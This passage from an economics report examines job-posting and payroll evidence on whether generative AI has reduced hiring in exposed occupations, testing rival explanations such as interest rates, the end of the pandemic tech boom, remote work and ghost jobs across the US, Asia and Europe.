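Even if AI did cause these firms to grow, they might grow at the expense of others. For example, a translation agency that uses AI could cut its prices, win customers from three competitors and recruit two more translators. If those competitors stopped recruiting, total postings in the industry could fall even though the agency's rose.

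The IMF's own work offers some evidence of this difference between firms and places. Jaumotte and colleagues found that vacancies asking for AI skills pay more, but that their spread is associated with lower employment in occupations with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it. In her January essay, Georgieva writes that employment in these occupations is 3.6 percent lower after five years in places with high demand for AI skills than in places with low demand. These findings don't prove cause and effect either, but they show that growth at firms asking for AI skills doesn't necessarily extend to the workers AI is most likely to replace.

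The IMF's explanation of the halt also depends on the share of exposed recruiting at firms asking for AI skills, which can't be worked out from the number of firms alone. Suppose recruiting for exposed jobs kept falling by 3 percent a year at the other 94 percent of firms. If all firms were the same size, those asking for AI skills would have to increase their exposed recruiting by 47 percent a year to hold the total steady. If they were large firms with 30 percent of exposed postings, 7 percent a year would be enough. The second case is quite possible, since large firms are more likely to ask for AI skills.

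A more convincing test would follow firms from the year before they first asked for AI skills and compare them with firms that had been growing at the same rate. The test would be stronger still if some firms had adopted AI for a reason unrelated to their own prospects, for example because a software supplier added it to a product they already used.

### Few workers change occupation

IMF staff did not see workers moving to less exposed occupations in response to the decline. About 5 percent of workers change occupation each year. At that rate, it would take two years for a tenth of exposed workers to leave the group if every change led out of it, and four years if half of the changes were to other exposed occupations.

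Staying in the same occupation isn't necessarily a bad sign. A bookkeeper who learns to check an AI system's work is still a bookkeeper, and the IMF describes this kind of change. But low mobility also means that people looking for their first job are likely to feel a decline in openings before people who already have jobs.

This is a particular concern in countries with many young people. The IMF expects Asia and the Pacific to need about 150 million new jobs over the next ten years. Lee cites the chapter's warning that future jobs in India, Indonesia and the Philippines are more exposed to AI than existing ones. Factories are more automated and hire fewer people than they used to, so these countries are counting on office and service work, where AI is most capable.

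Many graduates in the region already struggle to find suitable work. Lee reports that graduate unemployment is close to 30 percent in some emerging economies, and that about 70 percent of Filipino graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree. Neither figure measures AI's effect, but a further decline in office recruiting would make both problems worse. The IMF is more optimistic about aging societies, where AI could do some of the work of people who retire, provided that governments manage the short-run disruption.

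### The tsunami and the first rung

At the Bangkok meetings, Georgieva called AI a "slow-moving tsunami". Liu reports her warning that it could, over time, augment, downgrade or eliminate about 40 percent of jobs worldwide. Wee (2026) reports in *El FMI advirtió que la IA podría alterar el 40%* that she extended the warning to tax systems and education. Three weeks later, at a Santander banking conference, Georgieva again said that some jobs would disappear and others would change, according to Jornal Económico's *IA deverá afetar 40% do trabalho em todo o mundo* (2026).

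The 40 percent figure measures exposure, not a change in recruiting, so it doesn't show a larger effect than the 10 percent decline, which has stopped.

Georgieva's tsunami metaphor is also hard to test. A renewed decline in postings would fit it, but so would no decline, since the tsunami could still be on its way. The scenarios in the Asian chapter are more useful because one of them gives a time when the effect would appear, the next recession.

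InternetUA reports that World Bank president Ajay Banga doubted AI would eliminate entry-level jobs on a large scale and expected the changes to affect only the advanced countries that build large language models. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, disagreed about entry-level work, saying that AI was removing the first rung of the career ladder. Human Resources Director's *Get ready for an AI Tsunami hitting jobs* (2026) also reports his view that demand for graduates' first jobs is already falling.

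The Asian estimate can't settle this disagreement because it combines junior and senior jobs. If each made up half of exposed postings, a 10 percent decline could mean both fell by 10 percent, or that junior postings fell by 20 percent and senior ones didn't change. Tharman would be right in the second case. The American payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied lend some support to his view, but cover a different labor market.

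Banga's claim about geography is less convincing as InternetUA reports it. A country doesn't have to build language models to use them, since a translation agency in Manila can rent one from a company in California over the internet. Its customers in other countries can do the same and stop using the agency. It is more plausible that rich countries adopt AI sooner because they have more office work and higher wages to save on. This could explain the smaller measured effect in Asia's poorer economies.

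IMF staff could test both claims by using the postings they already have to estimate the decline separately for junior and senior jobs in richer and poorer economies.

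## Testing other explanations for the decline

When ChatGPT came out, central banks were raising interest rates at the fastest pace in decades, technology companies were starting to lay off people they had hired during the pandemic, and many firms had just learned to manage staff who worked from home. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists the business cycle, tighter monetary policy and global uncertainty as possible reasons for the weak labor market. The World Economic Forum (2026), citing LinkedIn data, puts hiring in advanced economies 20 to 35 percent below pre-pandemic levels and attributes this to uncertainty, monetary policy and the unwinding of pandemic hiring rather than AI.

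That verdict is about total hiring, whereas the IMF found that occupations exposed to AI did worse than others. To compete with AI as an explanation for that difference, a cause must have reduced hiring more in exposed occupations. No source records which other causes the IMF tested in its 700 million postings, so they can be checked only in the Asian chapter.

### Interest rates

When borrowing gets more expensive, companies postpone spending that pays off years later, such as hiring programmers to build a new product. Hospitals still need nurses for tonight's shift. Start-ups that rely on investors' money may stop hiring altogether, and banks need fewer loan officers when fewer people take out mortgages. Programmers and loan officers are both exposed to AI, but high rates also hurt builders, and most building trades have low exposure.

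If interest rates caused the relative decline, the gap should open as rates rise and close some time after they fall. The IMF's Asian comparison within industries doesn't rule out the possibility that rates affect an industry's programmers more than its other workers. An economist can account for this by adding a term that multiplies AI exposure by the interest rate, which allows exposed occupations to respond more strongly to rates. When Frank and colleagues controlled for interest rates in American unemployment records, the apparent effect of ChatGPT's release was no longer significant.

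This test is limited because interest rates and AI use rose together in 2022 and 2023. A regression can't separate the effects of two causes that move together, so the rate term may capture part of AI's effect. Later periods are more informative. The table shows the US Federal Reserve's main rate alongside the gap that Liu and colleagues at the World Bank estimated between occupations more and less vulnerable to replacement by AI.

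| | Federal Reserve's rate (upper limit, percent) | Gap in postings (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2022 | 3.25 | 0 (starting point) |
| First quarter of 2023 | 5.00 | about 5 |
| Mid-2023 | 5.25 | about 10 |
| End of 2024 | 4.50 | about 15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4.50 | about 20 |

The Federal Reserve's interest rate and the gap both rose until mid-2023. The Federal Reserve then raised its rate once more and cut it by a full percentage point in late 2024, but the gap kept growing. High rates can depress hiring for a year or more after they peak, so they could still explain part of the gap, but they are less likely to explain all of it.

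Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also limits how much of the decline start-ups could explain. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith followed Texas firms that were in the data throughout, so failed start-ups can't explain a decline among them. The more exposed firms cut their postings by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026, about as much as the decline Dodini and Smith found across occupations.

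Lee mentions no interest-rate test in the IMF's Asian chapter. The timing counts somewhat against interest rates as the cause, because the decline there came in 2024 and 2025, when several of the region's central banks had begun cutting rates. IMF staff could run a much stronger test by comparing countries, since Japan started raising its rate in 2024 while South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines lowered theirs. If interest rates were the cause, the gap should have grown more in Japan than in the other three.

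### The end of the technology boom

During the pandemic, people shopped, worked and entertained themselves online, and technology companies hired as if this would last. From 2022 they cut back on hiring. Their programmers, designers and marketing staff are among the workers most exposed to AI, so an ordinary correction after a hiring surge could look like AI replacing workers.

The choice of starting point matters a great deal here. In this invented example, exposed occupations boom and then return to where they were.

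| Postings | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Postings for jobs exposed to AI show a relative decline of 21 percent when measured from 2022, but none when measured from 2019. An economist can test whether the decline reversed an earlier surge by starting the series well before the pandemic and looking for a rise and fall, or by estimating the decline again without technology jobs.

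According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, American software postings more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell to about a third below their pre-pandemic level. Overhiring could explain even the drop below that level without AI, because a company that has hired too many people recruits below its old rate for a while.

Hiring can collapse and recover after a boom even if AI has no effect. For example, a firm with 100 programmers that loses 10 percent of them each year hires 10 a year to replace them. Suppose it expands to 140 and then decides that it needs only 120. In the first year, 14 people leave and it hires nobody. In the second, about 13 more leave and it hires 7. From the third year on, it hires 12 a year, which is more than before the boom.

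Indeed Hiring Lab has recorded a recovery in software postings since early 2025. This fits this account better than the idea that AI is steadily replacing programmers, because AI became much better at programming in the same months. But lower interest rates and a change in American tax law could also have helped. From 2022, companies had to spread their deductions for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive to employ. Congress reversed this for domestic work in July 2025. The jobs behind the recovery may also differ from those that disappeared.

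In Asia, job postings for more exposed and less exposed occupations moved almost together in 2021 and 2022. A large pandemic boom in exposed occupations should have made their postings grow faster, so this is decent evidence that the later decline was not a reversal of such a boom, provided that the data start early enough. Programmers could still be an exception. India's outsourcing companies, for example, recruited very heavily during the pandemic and cut back later than American technology firms did.

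### Remote work and offshoring

Most work that AI can do is done on a computer, as is most work that people can do from home. A firm that is used to its bookkeeper working remotely may realize that it could employ one in another country for a third of the salary. It would then post fewer domestic jobs for bookkeepers but not for cleaners, which could look like an effect of AI.

IMF staff controlled for how well an occupation suits remote work, which meant looking for a larger decline in AI-exposed occupations than in other jobs that people can do from home. This is the right test, but it depends on having enough occupations in which remote work and AI exposure don't go together, and there are not many. Psychotherapists who see clients by video are one example. Remote hiring also surged in 2020 and 2021 and later receded, so a single before-and-after adjustment would miss much of that rise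 and fall. Adjusting for each month separately would be better.

The control could also remove part of AI's own effect. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) relates firms' remote hiring during the pandemic to how often their later postings mention generative AI. A firm that has moved its files and meetings online for remote staff has already done some of the work needed to use AI. If such firms adopt AI sooner, comparing only occupations equally suited to remote work would hide some of AI's effect, and the IMF's estimate of nearly 10 percent would be too low.

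Remote work seems to explain one result that many people attribute to AI, the steeper decline of junior postings in American occupations exposed to it. Cerina and colleagues found that earlier exposure to remote work accounted for this gap, which opened before ChatGPT came out. One plausible reason is that beginners learn by sitting next to experienced colleagues, so firms whose staff work remotely prefer people who need less teaching.

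If employers were moving jobs offshore, postings for the same occupations should fall in rich countries and rise in lower-wage ones. The World Economic Forum's figures are consistent with this, with hiring in India 40 percent above its pre-pandemic level and hiring in advanced economies far below theirs. But these figures cover all jobs, not specific occupations, and India's economy was growing fast anyway.

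Offshoring may explain why the measured decline in Asia is smaller in the region's poorer economies, since some of the office work could have moved there. Lee doesn't report a separate test for this. IMF staff could check whether the occupations that declined most in richer economies grew in India and the Philippines, and whether jobs that have to stay in the country, such as signing off on local tax returns, declined less. Even then, the effects of AI and offshoring may overlap, because AI translation and writing tools make it easier to employ people abroad.

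### Slumps in particular industries

When an industry struggles, hiring falls in its typical occupations, whether or not AI can do their work. The IMF's Asian comparison accounts for this best because it compares occupations within the same industry.

In the World Bank study, Liu and colleagues first controlled only for lasting differences between occupations and for changes common to the whole economy, and found an average relative decline of 23 percent. The decline shrank to 18 percent when they compared occupations within the same state, industry and quarter, so local and industry slumps account for about a fifth of the original figure.

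More than a fifth of the postings in the World Bank's data have no industry code. The decline was steepest, at 40 percent, in administrative and support services, a category that includes staffing agencies in American statistics. About 14 million of that industry's 35 million postings were for professionals, which suggests that agencies were recruiting for clients in many other industries. If technology companies stopped using agencies to find programmers while hospitals still used them to find nurses, a technology slump would appear as a gap between programmer and nurse postings within a single industry. Repeating the analysis without staffing agencies would show how much this affects the results.

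### Two readings of American postings

Liu and colleagues at the World Bank concluded that AI had reduced postings for vulnerable occupations, while economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw little sign of a distinct AI effect. Both groups studied postings from Lightcast over nearly the same years and measured changes from the same quarter, so the data supplier, period and starting point can't explain much of the disagreement.

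The two teams compared different jobs. The New York Fed applied its cutoff of 0.2 to Anthropic's measure of Claude use. About 40 percent of American workers are in occupations that score zero, and fewer than 10 percent are in occupations that score 0.4 or more. The New York Fed therefore compared office jobs with a fair amount of AI use to nearly all other jobs, including cooks and drivers.

Liu and colleagues first sorted occupations into ten groups by exposure to generative AI. Within each group, they used Pizzinelli and colleagues' complementarity score to compare jobs that are easier and harder to replace. Secretaries, application programmers and university teachers are all highly exposed, but only university teachers are hard to replace by this measure.

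The exposure groups turn out to be decisive. The table shows the estimated relative decline, in percent, as Liu and colleagues added controls.

| Controls | Average | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between occupations, and economy-wide changes | 23 | 16 | 25 | 31 |
| Changes within each state and industry as well | 18 | 12 | 20 | 25 |
| Changes within each exposure group as well | 12 | 6 | 14 | 18 |

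(They read the coefficients directly as percentages, which slightly overstates the larger ones. The 23 percent is really about 21.)

Like the New York Fed, Liu and colleagues found in a broad comparison that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. When they grouped occupations by exposure to AI, the two groups moved together until the release and separated afterwards. The studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

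The strength of this evidence depends on the exposure index, and Liu and colleagues tried three. With the index that the International Labour Organization published in 2023, the decline began only after ChatGPT's release. With the organization's 2025 update, the decline was somewhat smaller and became statistically significant only in the second year. With the older AIOE index from Felten's team, it again began before the release. Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that the AIOE wasn't designed for generative AI and that the 2025 update incorporates what workers had experienced after the release. Even so, the result deserves less confidence because it fails the most important check, on timing, when the AIOE is used.

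The IMF also ran 400 placebo tests, each of which randomly assigned half of all occupations to the "vulnerable" group and re-estimated the decline. Hardly any of the random groupings produced a decline as large as the real one in the second year, and none did in the third. This is good evidence that the result isn't noise, but the tests can't distinguish AI from interest rates or a technology slump as the cause. Random assignment spreads programmers and secretaries across both groups, so it would average out the effects of those causes too.

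Two features of the World Bank's result are hard to explain by AI alone. First, the gap reached about 5 percent in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for four months at most. Liu and colleagues point to its record-breaking adoption and to how quickly firms can change recruiting plans, but few companies had decided by then whether staff were allowed to use it. Second, jobs with equal exposure to AI are not necessarily equally sensitive to the economy. University teachers, for example, may be safer than secretaries in any downturn.

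The Dallas Fed study by Dodini and Smith narrows the possible explanations further by comparing occupations within the same industry. It also used Lightcast postings and an Anthropic measure based on Claude use. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate, postings in Texas fell by 5 percent by the end of 2023 and by about 8 percent by early 2025. The same method gave similar results for the whole United States.

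Cerina and colleagues find a similar figure for total postings. They used 368 million Lightcast postings from 2016 to 2025 and compared the most exposed quarter of occupations with the rest in the same metropolitan area, industry and month. After November 2022, postings for the exposed quarter fell by 9 log points, or about 8.6 percent. They attribute this decline to AI, though they reject that explanation for the gap between junior and senior jobs.

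| Study | What it compares | Within | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Easier and harder to replace, at similar exposure | State, industry and quarter | 12 percent on average |
| Liberty Street Economics | Scores above and below 0.2 | Quarter only | Began before ChatGPT |
| Dodini and Smith | 10 points more automatable tasks | Industry | About 8 percent by early 2025 |
| Cerina and colleagues | Most exposed quarter and the rest | Metropolitan area, industry and month | 8.6 percent |

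Only the New York Fed didn't compare within industries, which is probably the main reason its answer differs. Its economists got similar results with other cutoffs, so the 0.2 cutoff is unlikely to be the reason. But the industry control can't fully explain the difference, because it alone didn't remove the decline before ChatGPT in the World Bank's data. The teams also applied different standards. The New York Fed treated an early start as a reason to doubt AI's role, whereas Dodini and Smith don't discuss the trend before ChatGPT's release in their article.

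The gap stabilized after 2023 in the New York Fed's chart but was still widening in mid-2025 in the World Bank's. This difference matters for identifying the cause, because a pandemic correction should fade, while a technology that keeps spreading should have a growing effect. Running the New York Fed's comparison within industries and showing every quarter would be an easy way to resolve much of the disagreement.

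The evidence leans against AI as an explanation for the decline in junior jobs. Liu and colleagues estimated a longer-run decline of 19 percent for postings asking for up to two years' experience and 10 percent for those asking for at least six years. But these are averages for the period after the release, so they don't show when the difference arose, and more than half of the postings don't mention experience. The New York Fed economists plotted the difference quarter by quarter and found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel.

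### Fewer jobs or different ones

If AI were reducing recruiting, firms that use it more should post fewer jobs. *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve note, combined Lightcast postings with a Census Bureau survey of businesses and found no such pattern across firms or industries. It concluded that AI hadn't contributed even modestly to the national slowdown in postings.

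The two studies sorted firms differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Texas finding that exposed firms cut back. Firms that adopt AI often have money to spend and plans to grow, which can hide a reduction in hiring due to AI. In the Texas study, Dodini and Smith sorted firms by the jobs they had advertised before ChatGPT's release, which later success can't change. They estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025, and a loss of that size would be easy to miss in a national total.

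The total number of postings can also stay stable while the kinds of jobs change. In the Georgia State University study, Khosravi and Liu found that firms changed what they hire for more than how much they hire, according to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*. LinkUp's own example is the "forward-deployed engineer", who builds AI into a customer's daily work. Postings for these engineers grew more than fifteenfold in a year. The jobs usually require senior skills and pay six figures, so they are unlikely to help a clerk who has lost their job.

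According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, about 52 percent of the fall in American job postings' exposure to AI came from a change in the mix of jobs, and about 40 percent came from changes in what the same jobs involve.

LinkUp cites its count of active American listings, which has stayed between 7 and 8 million since early 2022, as evidence of a steady total. This evidence is weaker than it looks because official vacancies fell from about 12 million in March 2022 to between 7 and 8 million for most of 2025. LinkUp's count may have stayed flat because it was adding websites, or because advertisements were staying up longer, while employers were recruiting less.

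A change in the mix of jobs is better seen as another way AI could produce the IMF's result than as a competing explanation. Relative postings for exposed jobs fall whether employers cut those jobs or replace them with others, but the two cases would call for quite different policies.

### The November 2026 vacancy report

In November 2026, Gibson described a report of a growing decline. That report is an edition of AI-LERT, an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and a French research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. The indicator uses vacancies that employers register with France Travail, the public employment service, and compares occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same sector.

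By the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of AI exposure was associated with 12.4 percent lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release. If the effect compounds, growth would be about a third lower in an occupation 30 points more exposed than another (0.876³ ≈ 0.67). Vacancies in fields such as accounting, law, sales and IT were 20 to 35 percent below the level expected from recruitment in their sectors. There was no significant decline in vacancies for manual jobs, health care, security and cleaning.

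AI-LERT passes some of the tests in this section. Exposure had no significant relationship with vacancies before ChatGPT's release. The decline appeared in the third quarter of 2023, a more believable delay than in the World Bank's data, and has deepened since. The European Central Bank halved its main rate from 4 to 2 percent between June 2024 and June 2025, yet the gap was still growing a year later, so interest rates are a poor explanation. Comparable estimates for Germany (10.8 percent) and Sweden (10.2 percent) make a purely French cause unlikely.

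Gibson mentions no control for remote work. The pattern by experience doesn't point clearly to AI either. The shortfall was 14 percent for jobs requiring less than a year's experience and 16 percent for those requiring more than four, a difference too small to be significant. A general decline in office recruiting would produce this pattern, although AI could too. Coface and the Observatory themselves say the results don't isolate AI's contribution.

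The estimate of more than 100,000 missing vacancies a year measures a shortfall against the trend in each sector, so a vacancy can count as "missing" when the employer has only replaced it with one for a less exposed job. Similarly, Coface describes the exposure score as a measure of technical exposure to automation, not of net job losses.

Other European data agree only in part. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, found that highly exposed occupations have lost share in online postings in most member states since late 2022, with some of the largest losses among software developers and sales and marketing professionals. But PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, which uses Lightcast data, shows broadly similar growth in French postings at all levels of exposure from 2018 to 2025. Postings for the most exposed quarter of occupations fell 16 percent in 2025, from 5.7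 to 4.8 million, but postings for the other groups also fell.

PwC doesn't compare occupations within sectors, which could account for some of the difference. French employers may also be advertising more office jobs elsewhere and registering fewer of them with France Travail. AI-LERT would then record a decline in recruiting when employers had only changed where they advertise. Comparing the two sources for the same occupations would show which explanation is right.

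*How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), a brief from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, found that postings in occupations exposed to AI rose in France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg. Its 75 million postings end in 2023, when the decline that AI-LERT shows had barely begun, so the two findings are compatible.

If AI-LERT is right, the decline hasn't stopped in Europe, as it had in Asia in the IMF's data up to April 2026. Slower European growth could be the reason, or Asian employers may be finding more uses for people who work with AI. The Asian decline might also have resumed since April, which the IMF could check once it has the summer's postings.

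## What posting data can and cannot reveal about employment

Even if AI caused all of the relative decline in postings, the number of people working in exposed occupations might not have changed. A posting adds a worker only if the employer intends to fill the job, finds someone, and isn't just replacing a person who left.

### Advertisements for jobs that don't exist

Some employers advertise jobs that are not open, which journalists call ghost jobs. A recruitment agency may want to collect résumés for future clients, and a start-up may want investors to think it is growing. A public body may have to advertise a job it has already promised to someone on its staff.

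Ghost jobs distort the measured change only if their share of postings changes. Suppose exposed postings fall from 1,000 to 900. If a tenth of them are ghost jobs in both years, real vacancies also fall by 10 percent, from 900 to 810. But if the ghost share rises from 10 to 15 percent, real vacancies fall by 15 percent, from 900 to 765. If the ghost share drops from 20 to 11 percent, perhaps because job boards have raised their prices, real vacancies stay at about 800 and the decline in postings comes from ghost jobs.

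Generative AI probably raises the share of ghost postings, since a manager can use it to produce a decent advertisement in a minute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing research by Emma Wiles and John Horton, note that AI can lead employers to create more postings with less intention of filling them. If managers of office workers do this more than managers of cooks and drivers, which seems likely, real vacancies in exposed occupations have fallen further than postings.

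Since January 2026, Ontario, Canada, has required employers with at least 25 employees to state in public job advertisements whether the vacancy exists. An analyst could count these statements to measure the share of advertisements in each occupation that have no vacancy, but the result would depend on employers' honesty.

### One advertisement, forty hires

A call center may keep one advertisement for customer service agents online all year and hire forty people from it. If AI then takes over half the calls and the center hires only twenty, it still has one posting, so a count of postings would not show the decline. The problem is probably worst at large employers with high turnover, and many of their jobs are highly exposed to AI.

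Postings can also fall when hires don't. In the tight labor market of 2022, many employers couldn't find enough workers. An employer that filled 70 of 100 advertised jobs then might now fill 70 of 90. If jobs became easier to fill to the same degree in occupations with high and low AI exposure, the relative decline in hires would match the relative decline in postings. But the shortages of 2022 were especially severe in restaurants, hotels and care homes, where exposure is low. The share of jobs filled had more room to rise there, so hires in exposed occupations may have fallen further behind than the postings suggest.

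Postings also miss jobs that employers fill without advertising. If the share of such jobs stayed constant, postings would still track changes in hiring, but recruiting habits may be changing. Applicants now use AI to write and send hundreds of applications, and a manager who receives 900 similar letters may prefer to ask the staff whether they know anyone. Suppose employers hire 1,000 bookkeepers a year and find 800 of them through advertisements. If they start finding only 720 that way and the other 280 through acquaintances and recruiters, postings fall by about 10 percent. AI would have caused that decline even though employers hired as many bookkeepers as before. To detect this, a statistical office could ask recently hired workers how they found their jobs.

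Internal moves can narrow the gap in postings between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. A bank with ten surplus clerks might retrain them as advisers, who are less exposed, instead of recruiting advisers from outside. Postings for both jobs would then fall, and the gap between them would understate the fall in demand for clerks.

### A million workers and 10 percent fewer hires

How hiring affects employment depends on how many workers leave. Suppose an occupation has 1,000,000 workers, 30 percent leave each year, and employers hire 300,000 replacements. Employers then cut hiring by 10 percent, to 270,000 a year, while the leaving rate stays at 30 percent.

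after one year: 1,000,000 − 300,000 + 270,000 = 970,000

after two years: 970,000 − 291,000 + 270,000 = 949,000

The annual loss shrinks because 30 percent of a smaller workforce is fewer people. Employment stops falling when the number of leavers equals the number of hires:

270,000 ÷ 0.30 = 900,000

A permanent 10 percent cut in hiring therefore becomes a 10 percent cut in employment, but only gradually. In general, if employers hire H people a year, a share s of workers leaves each year and employment starts at E₀, employment after t years is

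E_t = H/s + (E₀ − H/s) × (1 − s)^t

The result changes a great deal if the leaving rate changes too. In each row of this table, employers hire 270,000 people a year.

| New leaving rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 940,000 | 899,800 | 842,700 | 818,200 |
| 30 percent | 970,000 | 949,000 | 916,800 | 900,000 |
| 28.5 percent | 985,000 | 974,300 | 957,200 | 947,400 |
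| 27 percent | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The top row could describe an occupation in which employers also dismiss people. In the bottom row, hiring has fallen by the same amount, but employment hasn't changed.

Ordinary job changes can produce the case in the bottom row. When a translator moves from one agency to another, there is one hire and one separation, and the number of employed translators stays the same. If all 30,000 missing hires were moves of this kind, there would also be 30,000 fewer separations, and the leaving rate would drop to 27 percent. Workers would still miss out on some raises, because changing employers is a common way to get one.

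How quickly employment responds to a change in hiring depends on turnover. Employment takes about two years to move halfway to its new level if 30 percent of workers leave each year, and between six and seven years if 10 percent do. A cut in hiring would therefore show up much sooner in employment figures for call-center agents than for lawyers.

Lee reports that the relative decline in Asian postings has halted. Employment in exposed occupations would still keep falling behind long afterward if Asian employers reduced hires as much as postings and workers kept leaving at the same rate. In the example, too, employment keeps dropping for years after hiring falls once and levels off.

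### Dismissals, hours and pay

Postings contain almost no information about the workers an employer already has, so a study of postings cannot detect layoffs. An insurer could dismiss 200 claims handlers and go on advertising its other jobs as before. Layoffs have to be studied with other data, such as unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from these claims in California that layoff rates are higher among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

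Job postings also don't show cuts in hours. If an agency reduces ten translators from 40 hours a week to 30, it cuts the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs without changing its postings or its number of employees.

Many advertisements mention pay, but usually as a range, and the person hired may negotiate a different salary. The average advertised salary is also misleading when the mix of jobs changes. If employers advertise 100 junior jobs at $40,000 and 100 senior jobs at $80,000, the average is $60,000. If half the junior advertisements then disappear, the average rises 11 percent, to about $66,700, although no employer is offering more for the same job.

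### What American payrolls add

Researchers can answer many of these questions for the United States with payroll records. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues released a revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with ADP data through June 2026. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into fifths by the GPT-4 task ratings.

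From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19 percent

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed group. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment across all ages grew by about 6 percent in the sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

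The 19 percent isn't directly comparable with the 16 percent in the 2025 version, which came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. By the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that later improvements in their data processing changed the firm-adjusted estimates more than the simpler ones.

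The payroll records also show whether a fall in employment comes from fewer hires or more separations. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, for all age groups and levels of exposure. The most exposed occupations had no smaller a drop in separations than the least exposed ones; if firms were dismissing young workers because of AI, separations there should have risen or fallen by less. The gap opened because exposed occupations hired fewer young people. This is the best evidence so far that weaker recruiting has affected employment, though only for one age group in one country.

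Turnover could explain part of the difference between young and experienced workers. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves the age group within four years by getting older, so its size depends heavily on recent hiring. Suppose half the group leaves each year, including through birthdays, while only 15 percent of experienced workers leave their occupation. Cutting the hiring of young people by about 21 percent would then produce a 19 percent gap after three and a half years. The same cut for experienced workers would produce a gap of about 9 percent.

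Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates for workers over 35 are close to zero, with standard errors of about 3 points, so a 9 percent gap would probably have been detected. Turnover can't explain the whole age difference, and employers seem to have cut hiring of young people more. There could still be a smaller, undetected cut in hiring of experienced workers. The decline in French vacancies that Gibson describes extends to jobs requiring several years' experience, and it might take years to show up in those workers' employment.

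Hiring of young people can fall even when the number of junior postings stays the same, because a posting doesn't determine who gets the job. An opening for a translator with a year's experience may attract both a recent graduate and a 40-year-old whose agency has closed, and employers may increasingly choose the 40-year-old. This is more likely when there are fewer openings for everyone. It could explain the apparent conflict between the payroll results and the New York Fed's finding that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel.

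### How far the payroll gap can be trusted

The gap among young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, and when they control for remote work or for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. It kept growing after rates peaked. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25. There is no such pattern for use that complements the worker.

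Education is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation for the fall in young workers' employment. School closures during the pandemic, for example, may have left graduates less prepared. In the sample that starts in 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces this to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same control lowers it from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant. However, generative AI is good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, so the control may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

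The trend before ChatGPT is another concern. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, and nearly all of the remaining 17 or so came after November 2022. An ordinary correction should have stopped once the boom was gone, but a problem unrelated to AI could have continued to affect young office workers.

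ADP's clients aren't typical of the whole economy either. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it excludes firms that closed because it follows the same firms throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the sample with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, for 2022 to 2024.

| Gap between the most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | ADP payrolls | Household survey |
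|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 | −2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The household survey's overall gap isn't distinguishable from zero. Some of the difference between the survey and the payroll data may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 responses, since the survey's gap grows to about 5 points without weights. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar results. The payroll result therefore looks sound for the industries where most people would expect AI to matter first, but it would be a mistake to apply its 19 percent figure to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

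Base pay has hardly diverged between workers more and less exposed to AI. But it excludes bonuses, commissions and stock, which make up the largest share of income in highly exposed professions, so employers could have cut compensation there without it appearing in ADP's records. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab continues to update the employment series on its *Canaries dashboard*.

### Danish hours and earnings

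*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish government records of individual workers' earnings and hours to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, with monthly data through December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive.

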